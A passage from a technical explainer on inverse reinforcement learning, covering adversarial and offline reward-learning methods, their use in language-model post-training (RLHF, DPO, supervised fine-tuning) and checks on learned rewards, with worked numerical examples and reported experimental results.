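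The proof that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, also requires that any two states be connected by a chain in which each neighbouring pair can follow from a common state. The two-step example fails this condition if the state includes the number of moves made, because no state leads both to a position after one move and to a position after two. Restricting g to states is essential, since Fu and colleagues prove that a learned reward can give the right behaviour under all dynamics only if it depends on the state alone.

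The state-only version recovered the true reward in a test with 16 states, four actions and random transitions, although the proof covers only deterministic transitions. A version that let the reward depend on actions learned the advantage instead, and it did only slightly better than random behaviour after the researchers changed the transitions.

In a harder test, they learned a reward from the healthy ant, then disabled and shrank two of its legs and trained a new policy. With the state-only reward, the ant turned round and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130. Training on the true reward gave 316, while GAIL's old policy scored −59. The learned reward therefore transferred, but the policy trained on it scored less than half as much as the one trained on the true reward. Restricting the reward to states can also lower the score when the robot and its environment stay the same. On a simulated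 running robot called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that depended on states and actions, and 892 with one that depended on states only.

In *RILe*, Albaba, Christen and colleagues (2024) argue that AIRL's reward remains tied to its discriminator, which gives too little guidance in high-dimensional tasks. They add a second agent that uses reinforcement learning to learn what reward to give the policy at each stage, and report significantly better results on simulated walking tasks. This reward depends on the policy's progress, so it is less clear that it describes what the expert wanted.

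### One policy step for each reward step

These adversarial methods alternate between updating the policy and updating the reward, without fully training either one in between. Most of the theorems about them describe the end point of this process, and later work proves that such an alternation can reach it.

*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* updates the policy and the reward in each round. It computes the soft action values Q of the current policy and sets the new policy proportional to exp(Q). It then samples one trajectory from the new policy and one from the demonstrations, and moves the reward parameters θ by a small multiple of the difference in their reward gradients. The method uses no importance weights because every reward step uses fresh trajectories, but it has some error because the policy lags slightly behind the reward.

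The proof rests on a bound for that error. Let eₖ be the largest gap, in round k, between the action values of the current policy and those of the best policy for the current reward. Then

eₖ ≤ γ eₖ₋₁ + 2L |θₖ − θₖ₋₁|,

where L limits how fast the best action values change with θ. Each policy step shrinks the old error by a factor of γ, and each reward step adds a little new error. If no reward step is larger than δ, the error eventually falls to about 2Lδ/(1 − γ) or less. With γ = 0.99, that is 200Lδ, so slow reward steps matter.

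In the two-step example, the learner that was one update behind overshot with a step size of 1. With a step size of 0.5, θ rises to 1.10 without overshooting.

If the reward steps are proportional to 1/√K, the average policy error and the average squared gradient over K rounds both shrink in proportion to 1/√K. A zero gradient guarantees the best fit only if the reward is linear.

The theory assumes exact action values, which aren't available on a real robot, so the experiments used a few steps of a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm instead. On the disabled ant, training on the learned state-only reward gave a score of 188, compared with 320 for training on the true reward. The paper lists AIRL at 130.3, the same figure Fu and colleagues published, so that score probably didn't come from a new run under the same conditions.

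Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, replace the exact values with estimates from sampled trajectories. For linear rewards they prove two guarantees:

- With O(1/ε²) samples, the expert's return plus entropy is on average within ε of the best possible under the learned reward.
- With O(1/ε⁴) samples, the best policy for the learned reward is within ε of the expert's policy in every state, measured by total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions).

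Halving ε therefore takes four times as many samples for the first guarantee and sixteen times as many for the second. The second grows faster because the expert's shortfall under the learned reward is proportional to a relative entropy between the two policies, which is at least twice the square of their total variation distance. So guaranteeing that the policies are within ε in total variation requires a shortfall of order ε².

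Neither guarantee implies that the learned reward is the true one, but both are still informative. With an entropy bonus, a reward of zero everywhere makes only the uniformly random policy optimal, so an expert who prefers some actions to others is suboptimal under that reward.

Both bounds also include an extra error if no reward in the chosen class explains the expert well. Neither has a term for the number of demonstrations, although a small set can give misleading averages however many samples the learner draws. In each round, the algorithm must re-estimate the value of every action in every state, using a simulator that can start from any state. For the Pittsburgh road network, that would mean 900,000 batches of trajectories per round. Renard and colleagues acknowledge that this may be infeasible for large problems and report no experiments.

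The alternating scheme has nevertheless reached commercial use. He, Han and colleagues (2026) applied it to fraud records at Ant International, a payments company, in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward is linear, with features such as switching cards but keeping the same device after a rejected payment. A model adapted from the company's risk-control system simulates the response to each payment. The researchers report that adding the generated fraud sequences to the training data improved fraud detectors more than other generative methods.

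That result supports the generated sequences more than the reward weights. The method penalises the squared size of the weights, so if training converges, each weight (unless it hits a preset cap) is proportional to the remaining gap between recorded and generated behaviour on that feature. A feature that the policy matches without being rewarded for it gets a weight of zero, however much fraudsters care about it.

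### Where the solving went

These reward-learning methods still solve the decision problem, but they spread roughly one solution over the whole run. The bound above requires the policy to stay close to the best one for the current reward, so by the end it is close to the best one for the final reward. Relative-entropy learning solves the problem once, after fitting the reward, when the solution can no longer improve the samples. The nested methods solve it in full every time the reward changes, even though the previous policy is usually almost right.

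Spreading the work saves a lot when small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour, but little when good behaviour is hard to find in the first place. Renard and colleagues' bound on the policy's shortfall is proportional to a mismatch coefficient, which is the largest ratio, across states, of how often the best policy for the current reward visits a state to how often the current policy does. In the 20-step tree described earlier, a learner that moves at random reaches a particular leaf about once in a million tries, so the ratio can approach a million. Because the bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds, keeping the same bound would then take about 10¹² times as many rounds. Starting trajectories from every state in a simulator removes the problem.

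Reusing the reward in a new setting requires training a new policy on it. The disabled ant had to learn to walk again, and the PR2's pouring score fell from 84.7% to 34% with the new policy. Anyone who plans to reuse a reward should therefore plan for this training and finish it before discarding the policy that was learned with the reward.

All of these methods also require running each new policy in the environment or a simulator, so an economist who has only a file of hospital records can't use them.

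## Learning a reward from recorded data alone

The economist's hospital records may include trainees' decisions as well as the senior doctors' decisions that serve as demonstrations. If so, the trainees' decisions can replace the samples that relative-entropy learning normally collects by running a policy. If the records cover only the senior doctors, the economist can instead infer the reward from how often they chose each treatment.

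### Reusing old trajectories

Let b(τ) be the product of the probabilities with which the trainee, or whoever else produced trajectory τ, chose each action in it. b(τ) replaces the sampling policy's probabilities in the importance weights. The transition probabilities still cancel, but only if the old records and the demonstrations come from the same environment. For example, trips recorded in July are a poor substitute for samples if the demonstrations took place on icy roads.

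Software can log the probability of each action it takes, but people can't, so for them b has to be estimated. Small errors in the estimate multiply along a trajectory. If it is 10% too high at each of 50 steps, the estimate of b(τ) is about 117 times too large. Another option is to leave out this correction, as the table-tennis study did, and accept a reward that describes how the demonstrators differ from the people in the log.

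Some weighting of the old trajectories must also reproduce the demonstrated feature counts. If none does, the analyst, who can't collect better samples, has to allow more slack in matching the counts or drop features.

Jain, Doshi and Banerjee (2019), in *Model-Free IRL Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, tried relative-entropy learning on 260 recorded drives past a merging lane on a California freeway. The demonstrations were 12 drives in which the driver accelerated often, and the samples were a random subset of all 260. The learned weights were 0.08 for keeping a safe distance, 0.01 for saving time and 15.89 for accelerating to get ahead of a merging truck. The acceleration weight had a standard deviation of 7.62 across ten trials. Jain and colleagues doubt this weight because other methods fitted the 12 drives better with a value near zero.

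Non-expert records can be useful, though, because they show what the expert avoids. In a second test, the expert crossed a small grid and avoided the blue cells. Relative-entropy learning gave blue the lowest weight of the five colours because the random trajectories it used for comparison visited blue cells.

### From choice frequencies to rewards

In the causal model, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V is the soft value function. Since Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], the reward is

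r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)] = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Going from r to Q means solving the decision problem. Going from Q to r takes only a subtraction.

Choice frequencies determine only the differences between Q-values in the same state. Suppose a bus company manager decides each month whether to keep or replace an engine, and replaces 40% of worn ones. In the worn state, Q(keep) − Q(replace) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The two values could be 0.41 and 0, or 100.41 and 100, because adding the same number to both doesn't change the choice probabilities.

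Knowing the reward of one action in each state fixes the level, a result that Kang credits to the economists Magnac and Thesmar. Call this the anchor action a₀. Rearranging the identity gives

V(s) = r(s, a₀) − log π(a₀ | s) + γE[V(s′)],

where s′ is the state that follows a₀. There is no maximum over actions here, so this is a set of linear equations with one unknown per state.

Suppose that replacing an engine always costs 2 and provides a new one next month. A new engine that the manager keeps is worn a month later, and a worn one stays worn. The discount is 0.9, and the manager replaces 10% of new engines as well as 40% of worn ones. Then

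V(new) = −2 − ln 0.1 + 0.9 V(new), so V(new) = 3.03

V(worn) = −2 − ln 0.4 + 0.9 V(new) = 1.64.

The reward for keeping a new engine is ln 0.9 + 3.03 − 0.9 × 1.64 = 1.44, and the reward for keeping a worn one is −0.35. The calculation involves no search for a good policy and no experiments with engines.

The recovered reward does depend on the anchor. If replacing a worn engine really costs 3, the reward for keeping a new one is 2.34 instead of 1.44, and both versions fit the manager's choices perfectly. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can lead to wrong predictions when the environment changes. In a study they describe of people reading serial fiction, the anchor is to stop reading, with zero reward then and afterwards, which seems reasonable. "No treatment" is a much worse anchor for the doctors, because its reward depends on how ill the patient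 is.

Without an anchor, one can always use log π(a | s) as the reward, as the unrestricted version of AIRL in effect does. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives a short proof that this reward fits. Since exp(log π) sums to 1 over the actions, V is zero in every state. This holds for any dynamics, so even if engines never wore out, this reward would still predict that the manager replaces 10% of new ones every month.

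### Where errors come in

The identity uses the logarithm of the choice probabilities, so it requires accurate estimates of the probabilities of rare choices. With 200 records of new engines, it would be ordinary to see 8% replaced instead of 10%. V(new) would then be 5.26 instead of 3.03, and the reward for keeping a new engine would be 1.89 instead of 1.44. If the records contain no replacements of new engines, the logarithm is infinite and the calculation fails.

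A simple reward formula can extrapolate to states that the demonstrator never reached, but the data can't confirm that the formula holds there.

The expectation over next states causes a less obvious problem when Q is fitted with a neural network, the usual approach for large state spaces. The fit minimizes the squared error [r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)]², using the single next state in each record. Suppose that V(s′) is 0 or 10 with equal probability and γ is 0.9. Even if Q is exactly right, the error is 4.5 or −4.5, so its square is always 20.25. The fit can reduce this number by giving the two next states values that are closer together than the true ones. More records don't help, because the average squared error always includes γ² times the variance of V(s′). With deterministic transitions, this variance is zero and the problem doesn't arise.

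### The economists' two-step estimator

Hotz and Miller published a method based on choice probabilities in 1993. For a linear reward, Rawat and Rust describe it as follows:

1. Estimate the choice probabilities and the transition probabilities from the records.
2. For each feature, compute its expected discounted total F(s, a) after each state and action, assuming that the demonstrator keeps choosing with the estimated probabilities. Do the same for the future entropy bonus, H(s, a).
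3. Choose θ to maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices, with π(a | s) proportional to exp(θ·F(s, a) + H(s, a)).

Only step 3 involves θ, and it is an ordinary logistic regression with a known offset. Step 2 solves one linear system per feature and one for the entropy, so the 22 taxi features would take 23 systems. The nested method solves the decision problem again after every update of θ.

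In the two-step example, the recorded agent goes right three times in four. After either first move, it makes 0.75 more right moves on average, and its future entropy is the same. F is therefore 1 higher for right than for left, which gives θ = ln 3 directly. The nested method needed ten updates to get within 0.01 of that value.

Noise in step 1 makes the estimate less precise than the nested method's. The economists Aguirregabiria and Mira reduce this imprecision by using the fitted θ to update the choice probabilities and then repeating the procedure. If the repetition converges, it gives the same θ as the nested method.

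Estimating transition probabilities is impractical with many state variables. A later version by Adusumilli and Eckardt avoids this by using temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement-learning technique, to learn F and H from pairs of consecutive records. For linear approximations, it solves equations involving the average error instead of minimising the squared error, so the variance term doesn't arise. If the form of the transition probabilities is known, maximum likelihood makes better use of the data.

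### Q-learning on the demonstrations

Jain and colleagues also replace the transition probabilities with recorded transitions, but they keep the nested loop. After each change to θ, they run a version of Q-learning until the values almost settle:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r(s, a) + γ × average of Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′],

where α is a step size. Ordinary Q-learning uses the maximum over a′, which can't always be differentiated with respect to θ. The average can be, but it values each action as if the demonstrator would behave randomly from the next step onwards.

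This method, Q-averaging, achieved the highest likelihood on both the grid and the freeway. On a version of the grid where 10% of moves slipped sideways, its log-likelihood was −40.5, compared with −45.1 for a method that knew the true dynamics and −72.1 for relative-entropy learning. But the methods were scored on the same demonstrations they were fitted to, and the scores don't show that the reward is right.

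Q-averaging ranked blue above one of the colours that the expert had no reason to avoid. The expert sometimes slipped onto blue cells, and without a transition model or non-expert records, the method couldn't distinguish a slip from a choice. Relative-entropy learning had the worst likelihood but correctly ranked blue last, so its result is better for someone who wants to know what the expert dislikes.

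### IQ-Learn: one function for reward and policy

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) removes the inner loop by learning Q directly. For any Q, the best policy is exp(Q − V) and the identity gives the reward, so the method doesn't need to alternate between a policy and a reward. The paper proves that the resulting objective is concave in Q, although it isn't generally concave in the weights of a network that represents Q.

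For recorded data alone, with a penalty on squared rewards, the problem is to minimise

−E[Q(s, a) − V(s)] + (1/4α) E[(Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)])²],

where both outer averages are over the demonstrations and α now controls the strength of the penalty. Q − V is log π, so the first term is the loss for simply copying the demonstrator. The second penalises large implied rewards. IQ-Learn has no anchor, and this penalty is what selects one reward from the many that fit.

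IQ-Learn matched the expert on Acrobot, a simulated swinging arm, using only a single recorded demonstration. Garg and colleagues also tested a version that interacts with a simulator. With one demonstration, it scored 4,363 on the four-legged ant, compared with 4,700 for the expert and 2,299 for GAIL.

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the learned rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. Correlation ignores errors in the level and scale of the reward, so this result doesn't show that the learned rewards match the true ones. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they can't simply be reused in a different environment.

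### Correcting the single-sample bias

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2026) combines the copying loss with an anchor. Its method, GLADIUS, fits Q to predict the recorded choices and to satisfy Q = r + γE[V(s′)] for the anchor action, whose reward is known. A second network, ζ(s, a), learns to predict V(s′). Its average squared error estimates the variance of V(s′), and subtracting γ² times this error removes the bias. The reward is then Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a), so the method never estimates the transition probabilities.

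Kang and colleagues tested it on a standard problem in economics, a larger version of the engine example. Mileage runs from 1 to 20, keeping an engine costs an amount equal to its mileage, and replacing it costs 5. Each simulated bus supplied 100 decisions. The table gives the average percentage error in the reward.

| Buses | Nested method, true dynamics and linear costs | GLADIUS | IQ-Learn | Copying |
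|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.6% | 3.4% | 114% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 113% | 72% |
| 5,000 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 119% | 46% |

IQ-Learn's rewards were less accurate than an estimate of zero everywhere, which would have an error of 100%. Part of the gap probably comes from the anchor, a known reward that IQ-Learn's objective does not use.

Surprisingly, GLADIUS beat the nested method, which was given the true dynamics and the form of the costs. The score weights each state by how often it appears in the data, and over 99% of the records in one test had a mileage of 5 or less. At a mileage of 10, where there were no records, the true reward was −10. GLADIUS estimated −9.36 and the nested method −10.12, so knowing that costs are linear did help outside the data.

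Adding 100 irrelevant variables to the state, each with about 20 possible values, raised GLADIUS's error to 11%. The nested method can't run on a problem that large. The results are encouraging, but the simulated manager followed the causal model exactly, and real managers may not.

Kang and colleagues also argue that copying is the better choice for anyone who only wants to imitate the expert. In a simulated moon-landing task with one demonstration, copying achieved 103% of the expert's score, IQ-Learn 84% and GLADIUS 107%. With seven demonstrations, copying achieved 106%, IQ-Learn 105% and GLADIUS 101%. Copying didn't always score highest, but the extra work of learning a reward brought no consistent benefit.

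### Least squares instead of an anchor

If no action has a known reward, the analyst needs some other way to choose. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, start by estimating the policy with penalised maximum likelihood. They then consider every reward of the form

f(s) + log π(a | s) − γE[f(s′)],

and prove that these are exactly the rewards that explain the policy, with one for each function f. (Setting f to zero gives the trivial reward log π.) They select one of them by least squares, giving more weight to states and actions that the demonstrator visits often.

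Belomestny and colleagues bound the error in this reward, with separate terms for the estimated policy, the approximated transitions and the iterative algorithm that computes the answer. The paper includes no experiments. They state that they choose a representative reward, so more data bring the estimate closer to that reward, which may differ from the one the demonstrator had in mind. For the bus company, the least-squares reward may not match the maintenance bills.

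### Using the reward without an environment

Predicting how people would respond to a change still requires solving a decision problem, but without a simulator. As Kang and colleagues explain, this is easier if only the reward changes. If a hospital starts paying doctors more for one treatment, the economist can add the payment to the learned reward, attach the new rewards to the recorded transitions, and run an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm on them. Predicting the response to a new drug that changes how patients recover is harder, because the old records don't contain those recoveries. The economist would need a model of the drug's effects, perhaps from a clinical trial.

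## Applying the method to language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* maps this process onto an MDP in which only the reward is missing. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy, since it gives a probability for every possible next token. A trajectory is a complete answer, and a demonstration is an answer written by a person or a better model.

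The dynamics are simple and deterministic, because adding a token to a text always gives that text plus the token. The trajectory formula and the causal model therefore agree. This no longer holds in a long conversation, where the user's replies are unpredictable. Sampling is also easy, because there is no physical machine to damage and software can record the exact probability of every token it samples.

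The method is difficult to apply to language models because there are so many possible answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ answers of 100 tokens. The backward pass doesn't help, because it saves computation only when different paths lead to the same state, and two different texts never do.

### The pretrained model as baseline

A pretrained model is a natural baseline policy. It already writes fluent text, so the reward only has to explain how the demonstrations differ from what the model would have written anyway. Write π₀(y | x) for the probability that the pretrained model gives answer y to prompt x. The relative-entropy solution is then

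π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) adds up the numerator over all possible answers to the prompt.

Engineers who fine-tune chatbots arrive at the same formula from the other direction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model on people's judgements of answers, and then adjust the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β D(π‖π₀).

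The relative-entropy penalty keeps the language model close to where it started, since the reward model may be wrong about unfamiliar text. For any policy π, this objective equals

β log Z(x) − β D(π‖π\*), with π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The second term is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the best policy. When β = 1, π\* is the relative-entropy solution.

Suppose a prompt has three candidate answers, and β is 1.

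| Answer | Baseline probability | Reward | Baseline × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.15. C has the highest reward but is not the most likely answer, because the baseline seldom gives it. A model that always answered C would get a reward of 2 minus a penalty of ln 10, or 2.30, for a total of −0.30, compared with log Z = 0.77 for the optimum. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so C's probability is 66% at β = 0.5 but 20% at β = 2.

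We can also run the example backwards to estimate rewards from the demonstrators' answers. If they give the three answers 28%, 38% and 34% of the time, the logarithms of π/π₀ are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the original rewards minus log Z. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so we can't recover the missing constant. Learned rewards can therefore rank answers to the same prompt, but comparing answers to different prompts requires further assumptions. Ignoring the baseline π₀ would also give the wrong ranking, because the demonstrators give B more often than C even though C has the higher reward.

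### Getting round the partition function

Computing Z(x) directly is infeasible because it means adding up 10⁵⁰⁰ terms. Weighted samples from the pretrained model would work for the three answers, with a useful fraction of 56%, but that fraction would fall to about 1 in 100,000 if a text involved 20 independent choices of this kind.

Most methods that learn a reward from written demonstrations therefore sample from the model they are training, as guided cost learning does with its robot policy. The gradient is again a difference between averages, here over the demonstrations and over the current model's answers. In the example, if all rewards start at zero, the current model is the baseline. The first step lowers A's reward and raises B's and C's, in proportion to 0.32, 0.08 and 0.24 respectively. The model is then trained with some reinforcement learning on the new rewards, and the cycle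 repeats.

Pairwise preferences remove Z altogether. People usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, so companies collect such choices in large numbers. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person prefers answer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Rearranging the formula for π\* gives

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

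Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The probability of the preference becomes

σ(β log [π\*(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log [π\*(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)]).

In the example, the log ratios of C and A differ by 2, so people should prefer C to A 88% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimisation (DPO) on this step. DPO adjusts the language model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, and it needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty for leaving the baseline remains implicit in the formula, because π₀ appears there.

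DPO needs pairs of answers, but a demonstration is a single answer. One workaround is to pair each demonstration with an answer from the pretrained model and label the demonstration as preferred. With unlimited data and β = 1, this recovers the demonstrators' 28%, 38% and 34%. With β = 0.1, the fitted policy raises each ratio π/π₀ to the tenth power and gives C over 99.9%, although the demonstrators' preference for C was much milder.

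### The case for plain supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each demonstrated token given the text before it, which is the language-model version of copying a driver's turns. It does not require computing Z(x), because the network makes the token probabilities add up to 1 over the vocabulary at each step, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

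There is a good argument that supervised fine-tuning is enough. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning as the same objective with an added constraint, that the policy must be optimal for some reward. If the reward can be any function, this constraint excludes no policy, because every policy π is optimal for the reward β log(π/π₀). Supervised fine-tuning on enough demonstrations would learn the 28%, 38% and 34% directly, and taking logarithms would give the rewards. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of IQ-Learn, with no discount and no penalty on the reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a more general equivalence for deterministic dynamics.

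The usual objection to copying, that errors compound, is weaker for text than for driving. Errors compound because after one mistake, the model is in a situation no demonstrator was in, so it makes more. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the sequence's length. But Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a language model can only add tokens, so it can't take a mistake back. Practising on its own text therefore teaches it less about recovery than wrong turns teach a driver.

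A better reply is that the equivalence assumes an unrestricted reward and a perfect fit. Suppose the only demonstration is C. Supervised fine-tuning, if it runs long enough, gives C a probability of 100%. If the reward has to lie between 0 and 2, the fitted policy gives C 45%, A 37% and B 18%. (This adapts an example from *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024).) But this difference comes entirely from the cap on the reward, and stopping early or penalising departures from π₀ could restrain supervised fine-tuning too.

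The most convincing reply, from *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), concerns models that write out pages of reasoning before they answer, as many now do. Most demonstrations contain only the answer. The likelihood of that answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to it, which is as intractable as computing Z. A reward for the final answer avoids the sum, because the model can find its own reasoning by trial and error.

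### What the experiments found

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) traces adversarial reward learning for text back to 2018 work on recurrent networks. Slightly modifying supervised fine-tuning takes less computation. Wulfmeier and colleagues rewrote IQ-Learn's loss for recorded data as the ordinary supervised loss plus λ times the square of the implied reward, so setting λ = 0 recovers supervised fine-tuning.

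The method was tested on T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and on a PaLM 2 model. Accuracy on school mathematics problems and the quality of summaries improved a little, and the variety of answers increased more. On small subsets of the summarisation data, supervised fine-tuning overfitted and this method did not. An update took 196 milliseconds instead of 189 on the base T5 model, and 1,355 instead of 1,031 on the largest. Sampling from the model would have added 443 and 1,823 milliseconds respectively.

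They also checked whether the implied rewards measure quality, using a version of the method that mixes in some of the model's own samples. The rank correlation between reward and a standard score was 0.64 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics. When log-probabilities from supervised fine-tuning were used in place of the reward, the correlation was close to zero on all three tasks.

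*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* alternates between reward and policy steps and adds the penalty for moving away from the baseline. It reports a modest rise in the average score on a public leaderboard, from 59.47% to 61.03%.

Later experiments show larger differences. Cai and colleagues train one network as both critic and policy. The critic is given the expert's answer and the model's, and either picks the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns reward when the critic is wrong. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) return to matching feature averages, using the internal activations of a frozen copy of the model as features. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) learn a reward from eight named features of an answer, including its length and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

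| Study | Model and test | Supervised fine-tuning | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B, making 24 from four numbers | 40.7% | 54.4% |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 42.3% | 57.5% |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, poems that beat an expert's | 5.9% | 25.0% |
| Jelassi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B, programming | 48.3% | 54.8% |
| Wiliński and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B, wins against the original model | 79.0% | 72.1% alone, 85.8% after supervised fine-tuning |

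The gains in the first two rows come partly from learning to reason at all, since the supervised model was trained on answers without reasoning. The best competing method that trained without an answer checker reached 49.3% on the mathematics test, so the fairer margin is about 8 points. Reinforcement learning with an answer checker reached 66.2%. It is also hard to learn from the critic what the experts valued, because the critic is a whole language model. Cai and colleagues leave a more interpretable one to future work.

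Jelassi and colleagues' method rewards a sampled continuation for resembling the demonstrated one and penalises it for resembling the model's other samples. They prove that with a relative-entropy penalty the solution would again be the baseline times an exponential. Their experiments leave out the penalty and never compute the weights in the exponent, so they yield no reusable reward. Most surprisingly, the method also achieved a lower token-prediction loss on held-out programming data than supervised fine-tuning (0.207 against 0.289), although supervised fine-tuning minimises that loss on its training data. Two methods with the same optimum in theory can evidently produce different models after two passes through 100,000 examples.

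The results from Wiliński and colleagues suggest that reward learning works best when added after supervised fine-tuning. With 4,000 demonstrations, the learned reward alone did worse than supervised fine-tuning, but applying it afterwards gave the best result. With 500 demonstrations, the learned reward alone beat supervised fine-tuning by 64.6% to 57.9%. But on a different set of prompts, skipping the supervised stage worked better (71.7% against 66.6%). With a Gemma model, maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores after supervised fine-tuning won 75.9% of comparisons, while the learned reward won 61.8%. GPT-5.1 wrote the main set of demonstrations and another language model judged the answers, so these figures are weak evidence of what people prefer.

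*Beyond Imitation* derives its reward from supervised fine-tuning. Each token's reward is its log-probability under the finished model minus its log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through training. With the checkpoint as baseline and β = 1, the best policy for this reward is the finished model, so any improvement has to come from moving the model further in the direction training took it. The paper reports that the resulting models consistently beat the supervised ones on instruction-following tests.

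Any of these rewards can be over-optimized. When Wiliński and colleagues fitted their reward once and froze it, it had large positive weights on length. The average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, and the win rate after supervised fine-tuning was only 58.1%. Refitting the reward against the model's latest answers kept the length near 648 tokens and gave the 85.8% win rate in the table. As with the PR2 robot's fixed sampler, nothing had corrected the frozen reward. Because length was one of eight named features, the researchers could see from the weights that it was the cause. When they removed it, even the frozen reward gave a win rate of 83.7%.

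## Judging the learned reward

Wiliński and colleagues could see that their frozen reward favoured long answers because length was one of its eight named features. A reward inside a large network has no named features to inspect, and even named weights can look sensible and be wrong. The easiest checks show only whether the fit worked. Harder ones show whether the reward is good for training a policy, first in the original environment and then in a changed one.

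### Checks on the fit

The first check compares the fitted policy's average feature counts with the demonstrated ones, using new trajectories sampled from that policy. The old batch can't be used for this because fitting adjusts θ until its weighted counts match, even if the batch contains errors. In the two-step example, a pool of four samples and four demonstrations gave θ = 1.65 instead of 1.10. The counts matched within the pool, but a policy with that θ makes 1.68 right moves on average, compared with 1.5 in the demonstrations.

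A mismatch in feature counts can mean a poor sampler, unfinished training or, where outcomes are random, a model that relies on lucky outcomes. Matching the counts guarantees the demonstrator's return under a linear reward, but it does little to identify the weights. The three fits with different baselines would all match the counts, although their weights ranged from 1.10 to −0.29.

The likelihood of held-out demonstrations is a stricter test. With deterministic dynamics, the log-probability of a demonstration is θ·f(τ) − log Z, plus the log-probability of its actions under the baseline policy if there is one. An exact solver computes Z, but without one, Z has to be estimated from samples, and the logarithm of a sample average is too low on average. For example, if four trajectories sampled by fair coin flips contain 0, 0, 1 and 1 moves to the right, the estimate of Z at θ = ln 3 is 8, although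 the true value is 16. This error doubles the apparent probability of every demonstration, so a bad sampler can make a fit look better than it is.

The samples used to estimate Z should therefore be a separate batch, drawn from a policy close to the fitted model. If the soft policy is available, it is simpler to sum log π(a | s) over the recorded actions. This sum doesn't require Z, and it is still the right score for the causal model when outcomes are random.

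Held-out likelihood helps compare models and detect overfitting. But using log π as the reward, where π is the demonstrator's policy, reproduces that policy exactly, so no other reward can have a higher expected held-out likelihood, however little log π explains. For taxi routes in Porto, Snoswell and colleagues also measured the distance between the feature counts of the predicted and real routes, which doesn't require computing the partition function Z.

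### A new policy for the finished reward

The next check is to discard the policy that came out of training and train a new one on the reward alone. (For pouring almonds, this was the step that cut the score from 84.7% to 34%.) In a simulation where the true reward is known, inverse learning error turns the result into a number:

ILE = Σ |V(s) for the best policy under the true reward − V(s) for the best policy under the learned reward|.

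The sum runs over states, and both values use the true reward. If each move right in the two-step example is truly worth 1, the best policy has a value of 2 at the start and 1 after one move. A learned weight of −0.29 leads to a policy that always goes left, which has a value of 0 in both states, so the error is 3. Learned weights of 0.01 and 100 both have an error of zero because both lead to the best policy. This measure is enough for a robotics team that only needs a good policy, but an economist who wants the weights can't use it to check them.

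The error is summed over all states, including those nobody visits, so it tends to grow with the size of the problem. It is mainly useful for comparing methods on the same task. On a small simulated frozen lake, for example, Snoswell and colleagues' exact algorithm had an error of 55, while the 2008 algorithm had an error of 634.

Running the same solver on the true reward, or on a simple hand-written one, shows how much of a low score comes from the learned reward and how much from the solver.

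### When episodes can end early

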